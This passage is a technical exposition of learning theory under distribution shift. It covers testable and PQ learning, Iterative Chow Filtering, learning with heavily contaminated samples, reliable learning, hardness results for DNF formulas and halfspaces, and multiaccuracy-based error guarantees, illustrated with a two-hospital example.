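| Halfspaces, no label noise | Gaussian | d^(log 1/ε) | d^(log 1/ε) |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^(1/ε⁴) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^(k⁶/ε⁴) | d^(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | d^(log(s/ε)) | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | d^(√s · (log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) | d^(√s · (log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) |

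The exponent in the PQ column is already 10,000 for a single halfspace with noisy labels and ε = 0.1. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues constructed sandwiching polynomials that reduce k⁶ to about k³ for Gaussian inputs and fixed ε.

The tolerant TDS learner runs outlier removal with α = 1 and rejects the test set if the selector rejects noticeably more than a 2θ fraction of B's records. Its error is at most a multiple of λ, plus 2θ + ε. Using a PQ learner instead would give a worse bound with noisy labels, because PQ learning can't in general get both the error and the rejection rate below the order of √λ.

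The tolerant learner also accepts any test marginal that makes no set of patients more than twice as likely as it is at A. Step 4 deletes only regions that are at least ten times as common at B as at A, and such a marginal has none. B can therefore be at total variation distance 1/2 from A and still pass, for example if it treats only patients with x₁ > 0.

### Why matching Chow parameters is too strict for a selector

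Least-squares fitting and squared gaps both require L2 sandwiching. For DNF formulas, the known L2 sandwiching degree is about the square root of the formula's size, while L1 sandwiching, which limits only the average gap, needs polylogarithmic degree. The additive Chow test had already made L1 sandwiching sufficient for accepting or rejecting a whole test set. In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues listed the corresponding question for PQ learning as open, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* answered it two months later.

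A selector that may reject only a small fraction of A's patients cannot always delete enough of B's records to make the Chow parameters of the learned classifier h match those at A. Suppose A's scores are uniform on [−1, 1] and B's are uniform on [0, 1]. Let h(x) = 1 (benefit) for scores of at least 0 and h(x) = 0 (no benefit) otherwise. The average of h, which is one of its Chow parameters, is 0.5 at A. A selector that rejects at most 5% of A's patients can reject at most 10% of B's, so the average over B's patients is at least 0.9, even with rejected patients counted as 0.

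Yet B's patients are all familiar, and none of their scores is more than twice as likely as at A. The condition should therefore allow averages to grow by a factor R. For every nonnegative polynomial p of low degree, it requires approximately that

- the average of h·p over B's accepted patients is at most R times the average of h·p at A
- the average of (1 − h)·p over B's accepted patients is at most R times the average of (1 − h)·p at A.

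In the example, both hold with R = 2 even if the selector accepts everyone.

### The multiplicative transfer lemma

Let f be the concept that achieves the joint error λ, and let λ_train and λ_test be its errors at A and B. If the two conditions hold and the sandwiching polynomials of f have an average gap of at most ε/(4R) at A, then

test error on accepted patients ≤ λ_test + R × (λ_train + training error of h) + ε.

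The proof uses labels 1 and 0 for f as well.

1. If h and f disagree, either h is 1 and f is 0, or h is 0 and f is 1. So the rate of disagreement is the average of h·(1 − f) plus the average of (1 − h)·f.
2. Since f lies between p_down and p_up, these averages are at most those of h·(1 − p_down) and (1 − h)·p_up. Both 1 − p_down and p_up are nonnegative polynomials.
3. By the two conditions, each average is at most about R times as large over B's accepted patients as at A.
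4. At A, replacing the polynomials by f again changes each average by at most the gap.

So h and f disagree on accepted patients at B at most about R times as often as at A. Adding the errors of f gives the lemma. No step squares the gap, so L1 sandwiching is enough.

If f is perfect, h has a training error of 0.5% and R = 20, the lemma limits the error on accepted patients to 10% plus ε. A smaller R would lower this limit but, as the filtering algorithm shows, would let the selector reject more patients.

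### Iterative Chow Filtering

The learner first fits h to A's labels by polynomial regression, minimising the average absolute error. It then searches for a low-degree polynomial p that violates one of the two conditions, for example because the average of h·p over B's remaining records is far more than R times the average of h·|p| over A's records. If it finds one, there is a threshold τ for which the share of B's remaining records in the region h(x)|p(x)| > τ is at least R times the share of A's records there. The learner deletes this region and searches again, until neither h nor 1 − h yields a violation.

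As in spectral outlier removal, the ratio limits how many of A's patients are deleted. All rounds together can delete no more than all of B's records, so they delete at most about 1/R of A's patients. Setting R to about 1/η gives a training rejection rate of at most η.

Including h is useful in the earlier example, where the treatment helps exactly those who answer yes to the first question. Suppose h is wrong on a random 1% of all possible records, and B's patients all come from that 1%. A filter based only on moments finds nothing to delete. A filter that includes h can apply the polynomial that is 1 for patients who answer no and 0 for the others to just the patients for whom h predicts benefit. This picks out 0.5% of all A's patients and half of B's.

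With R = 20, the algorithm can delete this group. It can then delete those who answer yes but for whom h predicts no benefit, who are another 0.5% of A's patients and the other half of B's. It has then rejected all of B's patients, on whom h was always wrong, and 1% of A's.

The table compares PQ running times at a fixed error and rejection rate.

| Concept class | A's marginal | Earlier PQ learners | Iterative Chow Filtering |
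|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |
| Degree-2 threshold functions | Uniform bits | 2^O(d) | Polynomial in d |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave, standardised | None | Polynomial in d |

(The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets.)

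For DNF formulas whose size is polynomial in d, the new running time is quasipolynomial, meaning d raised to a power of log d. This essentially matches the running time Linial, Mansour and Nisan achieved in 1993 for PAC learning on uniform inputs without shift. The improvement matters only for large formulas. Ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, (log₂ s)² is smaller than √s for a million terms (about 400 versus 1,000) but larger for 10,000 terms (about 177 versus 100).

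The phrase "polynomial in d" can also be misleading. For degree-2 threshold functions on uniform bits, the exponent is about 1/(εη)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ when the error ε and the rejection rate η are both 0.1.

The same filter gives a tolerant TDS learner. The choice of R now balances two parts of the error bound:

λ_test + R × (λ_train + opt) + θR/(R − 1) + ε.

For θ = 1%, the third term is 2 percentage points at R = 2 and 11 points at R = 1.1. A small R therefore helps mainly when the noise in A's labels is large compared with the shift.

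It remains open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials at all.

### When most of the labelled sample may be corrupted

Filtering also helps when the unfamiliar records are in the training data. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who sees a clean labelled sample and can add labelled records, up to a total of Q times the original number, but can't remove genuine ones. The learner must output one classifier for the clean distribution, without abstaining and without a separate trusted sample.

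The guarantee depends on opt_total, the lowest error of any concept in the class on the whole contaminated sample. The classifier's error on the clean distribution must be at most

Q × opt_total + ε.

Suppose Hospital A has 10,000 genuine records and someone adds 30,000 false ones, so Q = 4. If the best concept is wrong about 400 of the 40,000 records, then opt_total is 1% and the limit is 4% plus ε. The 4% is the error rate the concept would have on genuine records if all 400 mistakes were among them.

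The learner has to allow for that possibility because it can't tell which records are genuine. Suppose the false records all follow a rule g that disagrees with the true rule on 20% of genuine patients. Then g makes only 2,000 mistakes on the contaminated sample, but a learner that chooses g has a clean error of 20%. The formula gives the same figure, since 4 × 5% = 20%. Klivans and colleagues prove that for any nontrivial class, no learner can guarantee a clean error below half of Q × opt_total, even if some concept labels every genuine record correctly. If the false labels are so inconsistent that every concept gets at least a quarter of the 40,000 records wrong, the limit is 100%, which every learner meets.

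Their algorithm ignores the labels at first. It searches for low-degree polynomials whose average size is small on clean inputs but whose total over the contaminated sample is large. It then deletes the records where these polynomials take large values. It chooses a threshold by the same rule as Iterative Chow Filtering, which adapted the rule to depend on h. With a ratio R of 80, the rounds of deletion remove at most 40,000/80 = 500 genuine records, or 5% of them. A preliminary step may remove a further ε/2. The learner then fits a polynomial to the remaining labels.

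This works because the best concept has low-degree sandwiching polynomials whose gap, p_up − p_down, is small on average over clean inputs. After filtering, the gap's total over the remaining records is also small, even counting the false ones. Some low-degree polynomial is therefore close to the best concept on all the remaining data, so regression can compete with that concept.

If the adversary can replace only a small share of the sample, ordinary polynomial approximation is enough. Filtering ensures that the approximating polynomial is rarely large on the remaining false records, and there are too few of these records to do much other damage. When false records can outnumber genuine ones, the polynomial also has to be accurate on the false ones. For example, at a fixed error, learning monotone functions on uniform bits takes about 2^√d steps when a small share of records is replaced,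 but requires a number of samples exponential in d when the adversary may double the sample.

The two uses of filtering have different guarantees. A PQ learner trains on clean labels, filters Hospital B's unlabelled records, and may withhold predictions for the patients it removes. Under heavy contamination, the learner filters Hospital A's labelled records and must then predict for every future patient. Those patients come from the clean distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a shift at Hospital B.

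## What has to be assumed about the training distribution

Most efficient algorithms so far assume nothing about Hospital B's patients but assume that Hospital A's records follow a Gaussian, uniform or similarly well-behaved distribution, which real hospital records rarely do. A distribution-free algorithm works for every training marginal. Rejectron is distribution-free and needs only a moderate number of records, but it relies on a minimiser that may take too long to run. The remaining question is whether a distribution-free learner can also be fast.

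### Learning when one kind of mistake matters most

Kalai and Kanade connected PQ learning to reliable agnostic learning, an older problem they had defined with Yishay Mansour. In that problem, the training and test data come from the same distribution, the labels are noisy, and the learner has no unlabelled test data. One kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when a hospital wants to give a risky drug only to patients it will almost certainly help.

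A false positive is a patient with the label −1 for whom the classifier predicts +1, and a false negative is the reverse. For every distribution of labelled records, a positive reliable learner must output a classifier with

- a false positive rate of at most ε
- a false negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε, where opt₊ is the lowest false negative rate of any concept in the class that has no false positives.

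A negative reliable learner swaps the two kinds of mistake. A class is reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds.

Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 100. The drug helps everyone over 70, nobody under 50, and a random half of those in between. Any threshold from 50 to 70 has an error of 12.5%, so an agnostic learner may choose any of them. At 50, all the mistakes are false positives, and at 70, all are false negatives. A positive reliable learner has to choose a threshold close to 70.

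### Why reliable learning and PQ learning are equivalent

Kalai and Kanade proved that a class has an efficient distribution-free PQ learner exactly when it is reliably learnable. One direction of the proof is their Slice-and-Dice algorithm:

1. Learn a classifier c with a small error on A's patients. Consider only the patients for whom c predicts no benefit.
2. Build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of A's patients from this group with their true labels, and the other half of B's patients from this group, all with the label +1.
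3. Run the positive reliable learner on this data. Reject the patients for whom its classifier predicts +1, and go back to step 2 with B's remaining patients.
4. Stop when a round would remove less than a fraction ε/2 of B's remaining patients, or when hardly any remain.
5. Do the same for the patients for whom c predicts a benefit, with the labels swapped.

The true rule f has no false positives on the artificial data, because it labels A's patients correctly and all of B's have the label +1. The reliable learner must therefore predict +1 for almost as many of B's patients as f does. If c is wrong about many of B's remaining patients in this group, the next round removes a sizeable share of them. It removes few of A's patients, because nearly all of those in the group have the label −1 and the reliable learner rarely predicts +1 for such patients. There are at most (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds,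 or about 46 for ε = 0.1.

For practical use, Kalai and Kanade suggest approximating a reliable learner with an ordinary classifier that gives false positives a heavy weight.

The other direction starts with noisy records from a single hospital. It treats the patients labeled −1 as hospital A's and those labeled +1 as hospital B's, with the labels of B's patients removed. Any concept without false positives labels all of A's patients correctly, so it can serve as the true rule. The reduction then runs the PQ learner and predicts +1 wherever the learner predicts +1 or abstains. The learner rarely does either on A's patients, so there are few false positives. A false negative occurs only if the concept predicts −1 or the PQ learner makes an error on B's patients, so the false negative rate is at most opt₊ + ε.

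### Conjunctions become hard and parities stay easy

Without shift, about 2,290 records and a simple elimination procedure were enough to learn a conjunction of 100 conditions. But Kalai and Kanade show that distribution-free PQ learning of conjunctions, which allows for shift, is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas.

Suppose a DNF formula with ten terms labels the patients, and half of them have the label +1. Each term is a conjunction without false positives, because a patient who satisfies one term satisfies the whole formula. At least one term covers at least a tenth of the +1 patients, or 5% of all patients. A reliable learner for conjunctions must do nearly as well, so its classifier has an error of at most about 45%, slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard method, can then combine many such weak classifiers into an accurate one.

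The hard case can be described with two hospitals. Hospital A treats only patients whom the DNF formula labels −1, and hospital B treats only those it labels +1. The true rule is one of the formula's terms. All of A's labels are −1, so they don't show which term it is. Each of B's patients satisfies at least one term, so a PQ learner can't safely predict −1 for any of them. But it must predict −1 for nearly all of A's patients. To do both, it has to separate the two groups, which amounts to learning the formula.

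Parity functions remain easy to learn under any training marginal. A PQ learner can label any record that is a sum of A's records, as the TDS learner did, and abstain on every other record. Some cryptographic systems rely on the apparent hardness of agnostically learning parity functions. PQ learning therefore appears to be harder than PAC learning and easier than agnostic learning.

### Whether learning DNF formulas is still an open problem

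AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026, but there seems to be no report that they solved the problem of learning DNF formulas. A proof that it is hard would also prove P ≠ NP, so people would almost certainly have noticed it. A fast learning algorithm might attract less attention and be easier to miss, since OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*.

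The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis affects one related result. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) cites a theorem of Koch, Strassle and Tan on learners that must output a DNF formula. The theorem rules out a certain almost-polynomial running time if a randomised version of the hypothesis holds. That version is false, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

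The main evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn comes instead from *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016), which derives hardness from an assumption about random k-SAT formulas. These are long lists of random conditions on n yes-or-no variables, with each condition involving k of the variables. The assumption, as stated in *On Learning vs. Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017), is that for every constant c there is a k for which no polynomial-time algorithm can prove that a random formula with n^c conditions is impossible to satisfy.

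Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that the algorithm that disproved the exponential time hypothesis solves the case k = 3 in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. This is far more than polynomial time, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the assumption. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives the hardness of DNF formulas from another unproven assumption, about simple generators of random-looking bits.

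### Turning a rejected test set into a selector

Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that any efficient distribution-free TDS learner, meaning one that works for every training marginal, can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. Distribution-free TDS learning is therefore no easier than PQ learning, even though a TDS learner only has to accept or reject B's records as a whole.

If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier is accurate for B's patients, and the selector can accept everyone. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the hospitals. Suppose it uses 1,000 unlabelled records and accepts 99% of the time when they come from A, but only 49% of the time when they come from B. Replacing A's records with B's one at a time lowers the acceptance probability by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more.

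If we fix suitable choices of the other 999 records and put a new patient's record in that position, the learner is slightly more likely to accept when the patient comes from A. This gives a weak test of which hospital a single patient comes from.

The boosting algorithm AdaBoost may be unable to strengthen the test. It gives more weight to patients the test classifies wrongly, then looks for another weak test on the reweighted data. If the TDS learner accepts the reweighted data, AdaBoost has no new weak test and cannot continue. The learner's classifier is then accurate for the reweighted version of B, which can be very different from B.

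Klivans and colleagues instead adapt martingale boosting, a method of Long and Servedio that uses a branching program. A branching program is a network of nodes that each patient passes through. At each node, a weak test sends the patient one step towards the "A" side or the "B" side. Different paths can meet at the same node, so T levels need only about T²/2 nodes, whereas a full decision tree would need about 2^T.

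At each node, the algorithm runs the TDS learner on just the patients who get there. If the learner rejects, the algorithm builds a new weak test and sends the patients on. If it accepts, they stop there, and its classifier is accurate for B's patients in that region. The program ends up dividing all possible inputs into three kinds of region:

| Region | What the PQ learner does | Why this is safe |
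|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Uses that region's classifier | The classifier is accurate for B's patients there |
| Almost only B's patients | Abstains | Few of A's patients are there |
| Almost only A's patients | Predicts +1 for everyone | Few of B's patients are there |

If "almost only" means that one hospital's share is at most ε times the other's, the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε of A's patients. Its test error is at most 2ε, with at most ε from regions of the first kind and at most ε from regions of the last kind.

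The construction is efficient only in theory. The number of levels is proportional to m² log(1/ε), where m is the number of records the TDS learner needs. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this gives 2.3 million levels and almost 3 trillion nodes. Classifying a single patient can require running the TDS learner millions of times. The result matters mainly because it shows that TDS learning is hard whenever PQ learning is.

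The proof requires a TDS learner that works for many training marginals, because A's patients at a single node follow a different distribution from A's patients overall. A Gaussian restricted to one node, for example, is no longer Gaussian. So it is still open whether the two models are equivalent when A's marginal is a fixed, known distribution.

### What follows for halfspaces

The equivalence implies that distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces to error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues describe learning an intersection of even two halfspaces as a long-standing open question. Learning an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces takes almost exponential time under certain cryptographic assumptions.

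Halfspaces are often easier to learn if they have a margin, meaning that no input is very close to the boundary. The margin of a record x is its distance from the boundary after rescaling x to length 1. But a margin doesn't remove the hardness here, because conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin. Let zᵢ be +1 if a patient meets condition i and −1 otherwise. A patient meets all 20 of 20 conditions exactly when

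z₁ + … + z₂₀ − 19 > 0.

The left side is 1 if the patient meets all the conditions and at most −1 otherwise, so it is never close to 0. With 100 answers per record, the margin is at least about 0.005, and it shrinks only polynomially as the number of answers grows. A fast distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces with such a margin would therefore give a fast learner for DNF formulas.

| Concept class | PAC learning | Reliable, PQ and TDS learning | Agnostic learning |
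|---|---|---|---|
| Parity functions | Polynomial | Polynomial | Believed hard |
| Conjunctions | Polynomial | At least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas | At least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas |
| Halfspaces | Polynomial | At least as hard as PAC learning intersections of halfspaces | At least as hard as PAC learning intersections of halfspaces |

Efficient learning therefore requires some assumption about A's marginal, unless these problems turn out to be easy. The assumption can be weaker than Gaussianity. The hardness results concern the worst possible training marginal, so they don't show whether a typical hospital's records are a hard case.

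### Asking for the labels of chosen inputs

Klivans and colleagues also found a way to learn halfspaces without any assumption about either marginal, if the learner can make membership queries. In a membership query, the learner chooses any input, even one that no patient has, and receives its true label. The learner must make all its queries before it sees B's records, because otherwise it could ask for the labels of B's patients.

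For a boundary through the origin, let w be the unit vector perpendicular to it, and rescale all records to length 1. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw artificial records from a Gaussian, ask for their labels, and average y·x over them. With the right scaling, this gives an estimate ŵ that is very likely within γ/3 of w, for any chosen γ.
2. Trust the prediction for a record x only if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. The error in ŵ changes the value by at most γ/3, so every trusted prediction is correct. Every record with a margin of at least γ is trusted.
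3. Set aside A's trusted records, rescale the remaining ones, and repeat.

Without the rescaling, the algorithm could fail immediately, because all of A's patients might be extremely close to the boundary. A Forster transform changes the coordinates linearly and then rescales each record to length 1 again. This spreads the records out so that the average of (v·x)² is about 1/d for every unit vector v. For any boundary, at least 1/(4d) of the records then have a margin of at least 1/(2√d). For d = 100, at least 0.25% of them have a margin of at least 0.05. If too many records lie in a lower-dimensional subspace for this to work, the algorithm transforms the records in that subspace first.

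The transform turns a halfspace into another halfspace, so the algorithm can repeat the same steps in the new coordinates. After at most 4d ln(2/ε) rounds, only a fraction ε/2 of A's records are left. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,200 rounds. The learner labels a new patient using the first round whose prediction counts as reliable for that patient, and abstains if there is no such round. For boundaries that don't pass through the origin, the algorithm adds a measurement that is 1 for every patient.

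With high probability, the classifier makes no errors on the patients it accepts, and it never uses B's records. An earlier exponential lower bound for learners of this kind doesn't apply, because it covers only learners whose queries are restricted to a ball of bounded size.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but with d = 100 its stated constants imply about a billion queries per round. Hospital A can't find out how a treatment would have worked for a billion hypothetical patients. Queries are more realistic when a computer simulation supplies the labels.

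Membership queries also don't help with every problem. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) uses them to learn DNF formulas in polynomial time, but only formulas with up to about (log n)² terms, where n is the number of variables. Klivans and colleagues contrast their result with that of Lange and Qiao, who proved in 2025 that membership queries add no power in testable agnostic learning. Noise is one plausible reason for the difference. If a single halfspace determines every label, the answers about artificial records also reveal the labels of real ones, but they may not if the noise is arbitrary.

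### Testing or choosing the training distribution

Hospital A can sometimes test the assumption. The soundness proof for the moment-matching algorithm uses only the Gaussian's low-degree moments, so A can compare the moments of its own data with them, just as B does. If both hospitals pass, the error bound holds even if neither marginal is Gaussian. If A fails, it knows that the guarantee doesn't apply, but it still has no efficient algorithm.

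In other cases, the designer can choose the training distribution. For example, someone who gets labels from a simulation can run it on Gaussian inputs. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved that training on the test distribution isn't always best for an efficient learner, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

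In a version where each input consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, a secret 100-bit key determines the labelling rule. Anyone who knows the key can compute every label quickly, but an efficient learner without the key cannot tell the labels from coin tosses. The labels of 100 exceptional inputs are the bits of the key. The test distribution is uniform over all 2^100 inputs.

- If the training distribution is also uniform, the learner will practically never see an exceptional input. No efficient learner can do much better than guessing.
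- If the training distribution is uniform over the 100 exceptional inputs, about 920 records are enough to see all of them with probability 99%. The learner can then read off the key and label every input correctly.

In the successful case, the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1. The advantage comes entirely from the limit on computing time. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2^100 possible keys, and by the formula for finite classes, about 1,480 uniform records would be enough for it to reach an error of 5% with probability 99%.

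Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

Choosing a convenient training distribution can also make B's patients look less like the training data, so a strict test rejects them even if the classifier is accurate. A designer who chooses the training distribution for speed also needs a test that accepts the kinds of patient B is likely to have, as the universal learners do.

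## Error guarantees when no classifier in the class is perfect

Hospital records contain mistakes, and the same treatment may work differently in two hospitals. In either case, there may be no classifier in the class that labels every patient correctly, so we can't guarantee that a learner's test error is at most ε. We can only guarantee that it does nearly as well as some benchmark.

The most ambitious benchmark would be the lowest test error of any concept in the class, but no learner can guarantee it. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 100 in both hospitals. At A, the treatment helps everyone aged 60 or over. B uses a different dose, which helps only those aged 64 or over. The rule "patients aged 64 or over benefit" has a test error of 0. But B's unlabelled records would look the same if the dose had not changed, so no learner can find this rule.

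The joint error λ does reflect the change. People aged 60 to 64 make up 5% of each hospital's patients and have opposite labels at the two hospitals. Any classifier is wrong about each of these ages at either A or B, so λ is 5%.

### Why a learner cannot beat λ

A TDS learner has to accept B's records because the marginals are equal. If the dose had not changed, λ would be 0, and the learner's classifier could disagree with the age-60 rule on at most a fraction ε of patients. The learner receives the same data after the change, so it outputs the same classifier, which now has a test error of at least 5% − ε, or λ − ε.

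Klivans and colleagues prove the general result with a more drastic change, in which every label at B is the opposite of what it would be at A. Then λ is 1, and a classifier within ε of the true rule at A misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − ε of B's patients. For a learner to guarantee a test error of at most cλ + ε, c must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε, or 0.9 for ε = 0.05. The argument works for any training marginal and any class that contains the opposite of each of its concepts. More data or computing time would not help, because A's records give too little information about B for any learner to succeed. Klivans and colleagues call their construction contrived for this reason. The changed dose causes a milder form of the same problem.

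### From 32λ to λ + opt

The 2023 moment-matching learner guarantees a test error of at most 32λ + ε. This is better than random guessing only if λ is below 1/64, or about 1.6%.

For halfspaces through the origin and Gaussian training inputs, Klivans and colleagues also give a fully polynomial algorithm that tolerates noise:

1. Run a known noise-tolerant learner on A's records. It finds a direction v̂ whose halfspace has a training error of at most a constant times opt, plus ε.
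2. Bound the angle between v̂ and the direction of the concept that achieves λ. Under a Gaussian, two halfspaces through the origin disagree on a share of patients equal to their angle divided by 180°. If they disagree on at most 10% of A's patients, the angle is at most 18°.
3. Check on B's records that no halfspace within this angle of v̂ disagrees with it much more often than it would at A. A test from testable agnostic learning does this with low-order moments.

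The resulting error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.

In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the guarantee to λ + opt + ε for every class with low-degree L1 sandwiching polynomials. An agnostic learner brings the training error down to about opt, and the Chow test ensures a small localised discrepancy. The classical bound then gives the result. Since opt ≤ λ, the guarantee is at most 2λ + ε. Achieving that bound had previously required unlimited computing time.

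Their faster tests tolerate much less noise. For an intersection of k halfspaces, the universal learner with the boundary test reaches an error of order ε only if λ is at most about e^(−k/ε). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this limit is about 2 × 10^(−9) for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The Chow test tolerates a λ of order ε but takes far longer to run.

Noise weakens the error guarantee more for a learner that abstains on individual patients. Klivans and colleagues show that a distribution-free TDS learner with error of order λ yields a PQ learner with error of order λ/η and rejection rate of order η, for any chosen η. Setting η = √λ makes both the error and the rejection rate of order √λ.

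### An odd result when nothing changes

Suppose the two hospitals have the same patients and outcomes, and the best concept is wrong 5% of the time. Then opt is 0.05, λ is 0.10, and the error guarantee, λ + opt, is 0.15. Ordinary agnostic learning guarantees an error of at most 0.05 + ε.

The classifier itself need not be worse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method starts with an agnostic learner, so its classifier would have an error of about 0.05 here. The guarantee is weaker because the learner can't detect that B's outcomes follow the same pattern as A's.

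The weak guarantee causes a problem for hardness results. Stavropoulos cites a fully polynomial algorithm by Amit Daniely that learns Gaussian halfspaces to error (1 + μ) · opt + ε, for any constant μ > 0. The lower bound of d^(1/ε²) applies only to learners that reach opt + ε, so it does not rule out a much faster TDS learner that may have an error of 3 · opt + ε without shift.

### Imitating the labels

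In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a benchmark that removes opt from the guarantee. The benchmark relies on multiaccuracy, an idea from complexity theory and algorithmic fairness research. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues describe multiaccuracy as a form of imitation in which no concept in the class can distinguish the classifier's predictions from real labels.

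Let y be the true label. The multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is

maximum over f in the class of [Pr_A(h ≠ f) − Pr_A(y ≠ f)].

If this is at most ε, a concept that mispredicts 30% of A's outcomes disagrees with h on at most 30% + ε of A's patients. If the class also contains the opposite concept, the disagreement is at least 30% − ε.

For example, suppose ages again range evenly from 20 to 100 in both hospitals. At A, the treatment helps everyone aged 68 or over, nobody under 60, and a random half of the 10% of patients in between. Every threshold from 60 to 68 has a training error of 5%, so an agnostic learner may choose 60. A multiaccurate classifier can instead predict benefit with probability 1/2 for each patient aged 60 to 68. Its predictions follow the same distribution as A's labels, so its multiaccuracy error is 0.

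Now suppose that at B the treatment helps exactly those aged 68 or over. The rule that predicts benefit for that group has an error of 5% at A and 0 at B, so λ is 5%.

| Classifier | Guarantee | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from age 60 | λ + opt = 10% | 10% |
| Coin toss from 60 to 68 | λ = 5% | 5% |

If the treatment at B instead helped everyone aged 60 or over, the threshold 60 would be perfect and the threshold 68 would have a test error of 10%. The coin toss would still have 5%. (In this example, a fixed threshold of 64 would do just as well.)

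Sometimes only a randomised classifier can achieve a low multiaccuracy error. Suppose every patient at A is exactly 60 years old and the treatment helps half of them. A fixed classifier gives them all the same label. The concept that gives everyone the opposite label is wrong about half of the outcomes but disagrees with the classifier on every patient, so the multiaccuracy error is 1/2. Labelling each patient by a coin toss reduces the error to 0. If no single input is common at A, as with Gaussian inputs, standard methods can replace the coin tosses with a fixed rule.

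### Shift multiaccuracy

The shift multiaccuracy error compares h's predictions at B with the labels at A. It is

maximum over f in the class of [Pr_B(h ≠ f) − Pr_A(y ≠ f)].

The definition uses only B's inputs and A's labelled records, so a learner can estimate the error without labels from B. In the age example, suppose all of B's patients are between 60 and 68. The coin-tossing classifier disagrees with every threshold in that range on half of B's patients, while those thresholds have a training error of 5%. Its shift multiaccuracy error is therefore 45%, which correctly indicates that the classifier might do badly on B's patients.

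Two short inequalities connect this quantity to the test error. The first is

shift multiaccuracy error ≤ multiaccuracy error + localised discrepancy,

where the localised discrepancy compares h with every concept in the class. To prove it, take any concept f. By the definition of the localised discrepancy, h and f disagree at B at most that much more often than at A. By the definition of multiaccuracy error, they disagree at A at most as often as f is wrong there, plus the multiaccuracy error. Subtracting the training error of f gives the inequality.

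The other inequality is

test error of h ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error.

Let f be the concept that achieves λ. As in the classical proof, the test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the rate at which h and f disagree at B. That rate is at most the training error of f plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The training and test errors of f add up to λ.

If training brings the multiaccuracy error down to ε, combining the inequalities gives

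test error of h ≤ λ + localised discrepancy + ε.

The classical proof bounds the disagreement between h and f at A by the sum of their training errors, which is how opt enters the bound. Multiaccuracy bounds that disagreement by the training error of f alone. With opt = 0.05 and no shift, the guaranteed error bound falls from 0.15 to 0.10.

### Training a multiaccurate classifier

An agnostic learner is enough to train such a classifier. Let p(x) be the average label that a randomised classifier gives to input x, so p(x) = 0 means a fair coin toss. Training starts with p = 0 everywhere. If the multiaccuracy error is above ε, the average of f(x)(y − p(x)) is above 2ε for some concept f. An agnostic learner can search for such a concept because the task is to predict the remaining error, y − p(x).

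Adding 2ε · f to p and clipping the result to [−1, 1] lowers the average of (y − p)² by at least 4ε². The average starts at 1, so if every search finds the best concept, training stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 25 for ε = 0.1.

Stavropoulos redefines agnostic TDS learning so that a learner may accept only if its classifier has a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. As before, it must accept when the marginals are equal. The known algorithms based on sandwiching polynomials can meet this stricter requirement by training a multiaccurate classifier instead of an accurate one, then running the same Chow test.

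The requirement is equivalent to a test error of at most λ + ε under every possible labelling of B's patients. The inequality above shows that the requirement implies this bound. For the converse, suppose B's labels follow some concept f. Then λ is at most the training error of f, and the test error of h is the rate at which h and f disagree at B. If the bound holds, this rate exceeds the training error of f by at most ε. Since this is true for every such f, the shift multiaccuracy error is at most ε.

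### Getting back to ordinary agnostic learning

Without shift, λ is 2 · opt, so the new bound still allows twice the error of the best concept. A classifier that imitates the labels can have almost this much error. Suppose the treatment helps everyone over 60 and nobody else, apart from a random 5% of exceptions at every age. The age-60 rule has an error of 5%. The imitating classifier also makes random exceptions for 5% of patients, but these are rarely the true exceptions, so its error without shift is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, even though it has a better guarantee than the age-60 rule.

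A multiaccurate classifier can even be no better than random guessing on its own. In a three-answer version of an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, each record consists of three random yes-or-no answers, and the true label is the third. The class contains only rules that depend on the number of yes answers. Swapping the first and third answers doesn't change the output of any such rule, so a classifier that copies the first answer is perfectly multiaccurate, yet it is wrong half the time. The best rule in the class predicts the majority answer and is wrong a quarter of the time, so the copying classifier's error exactly equals the bound of 2 · opt.

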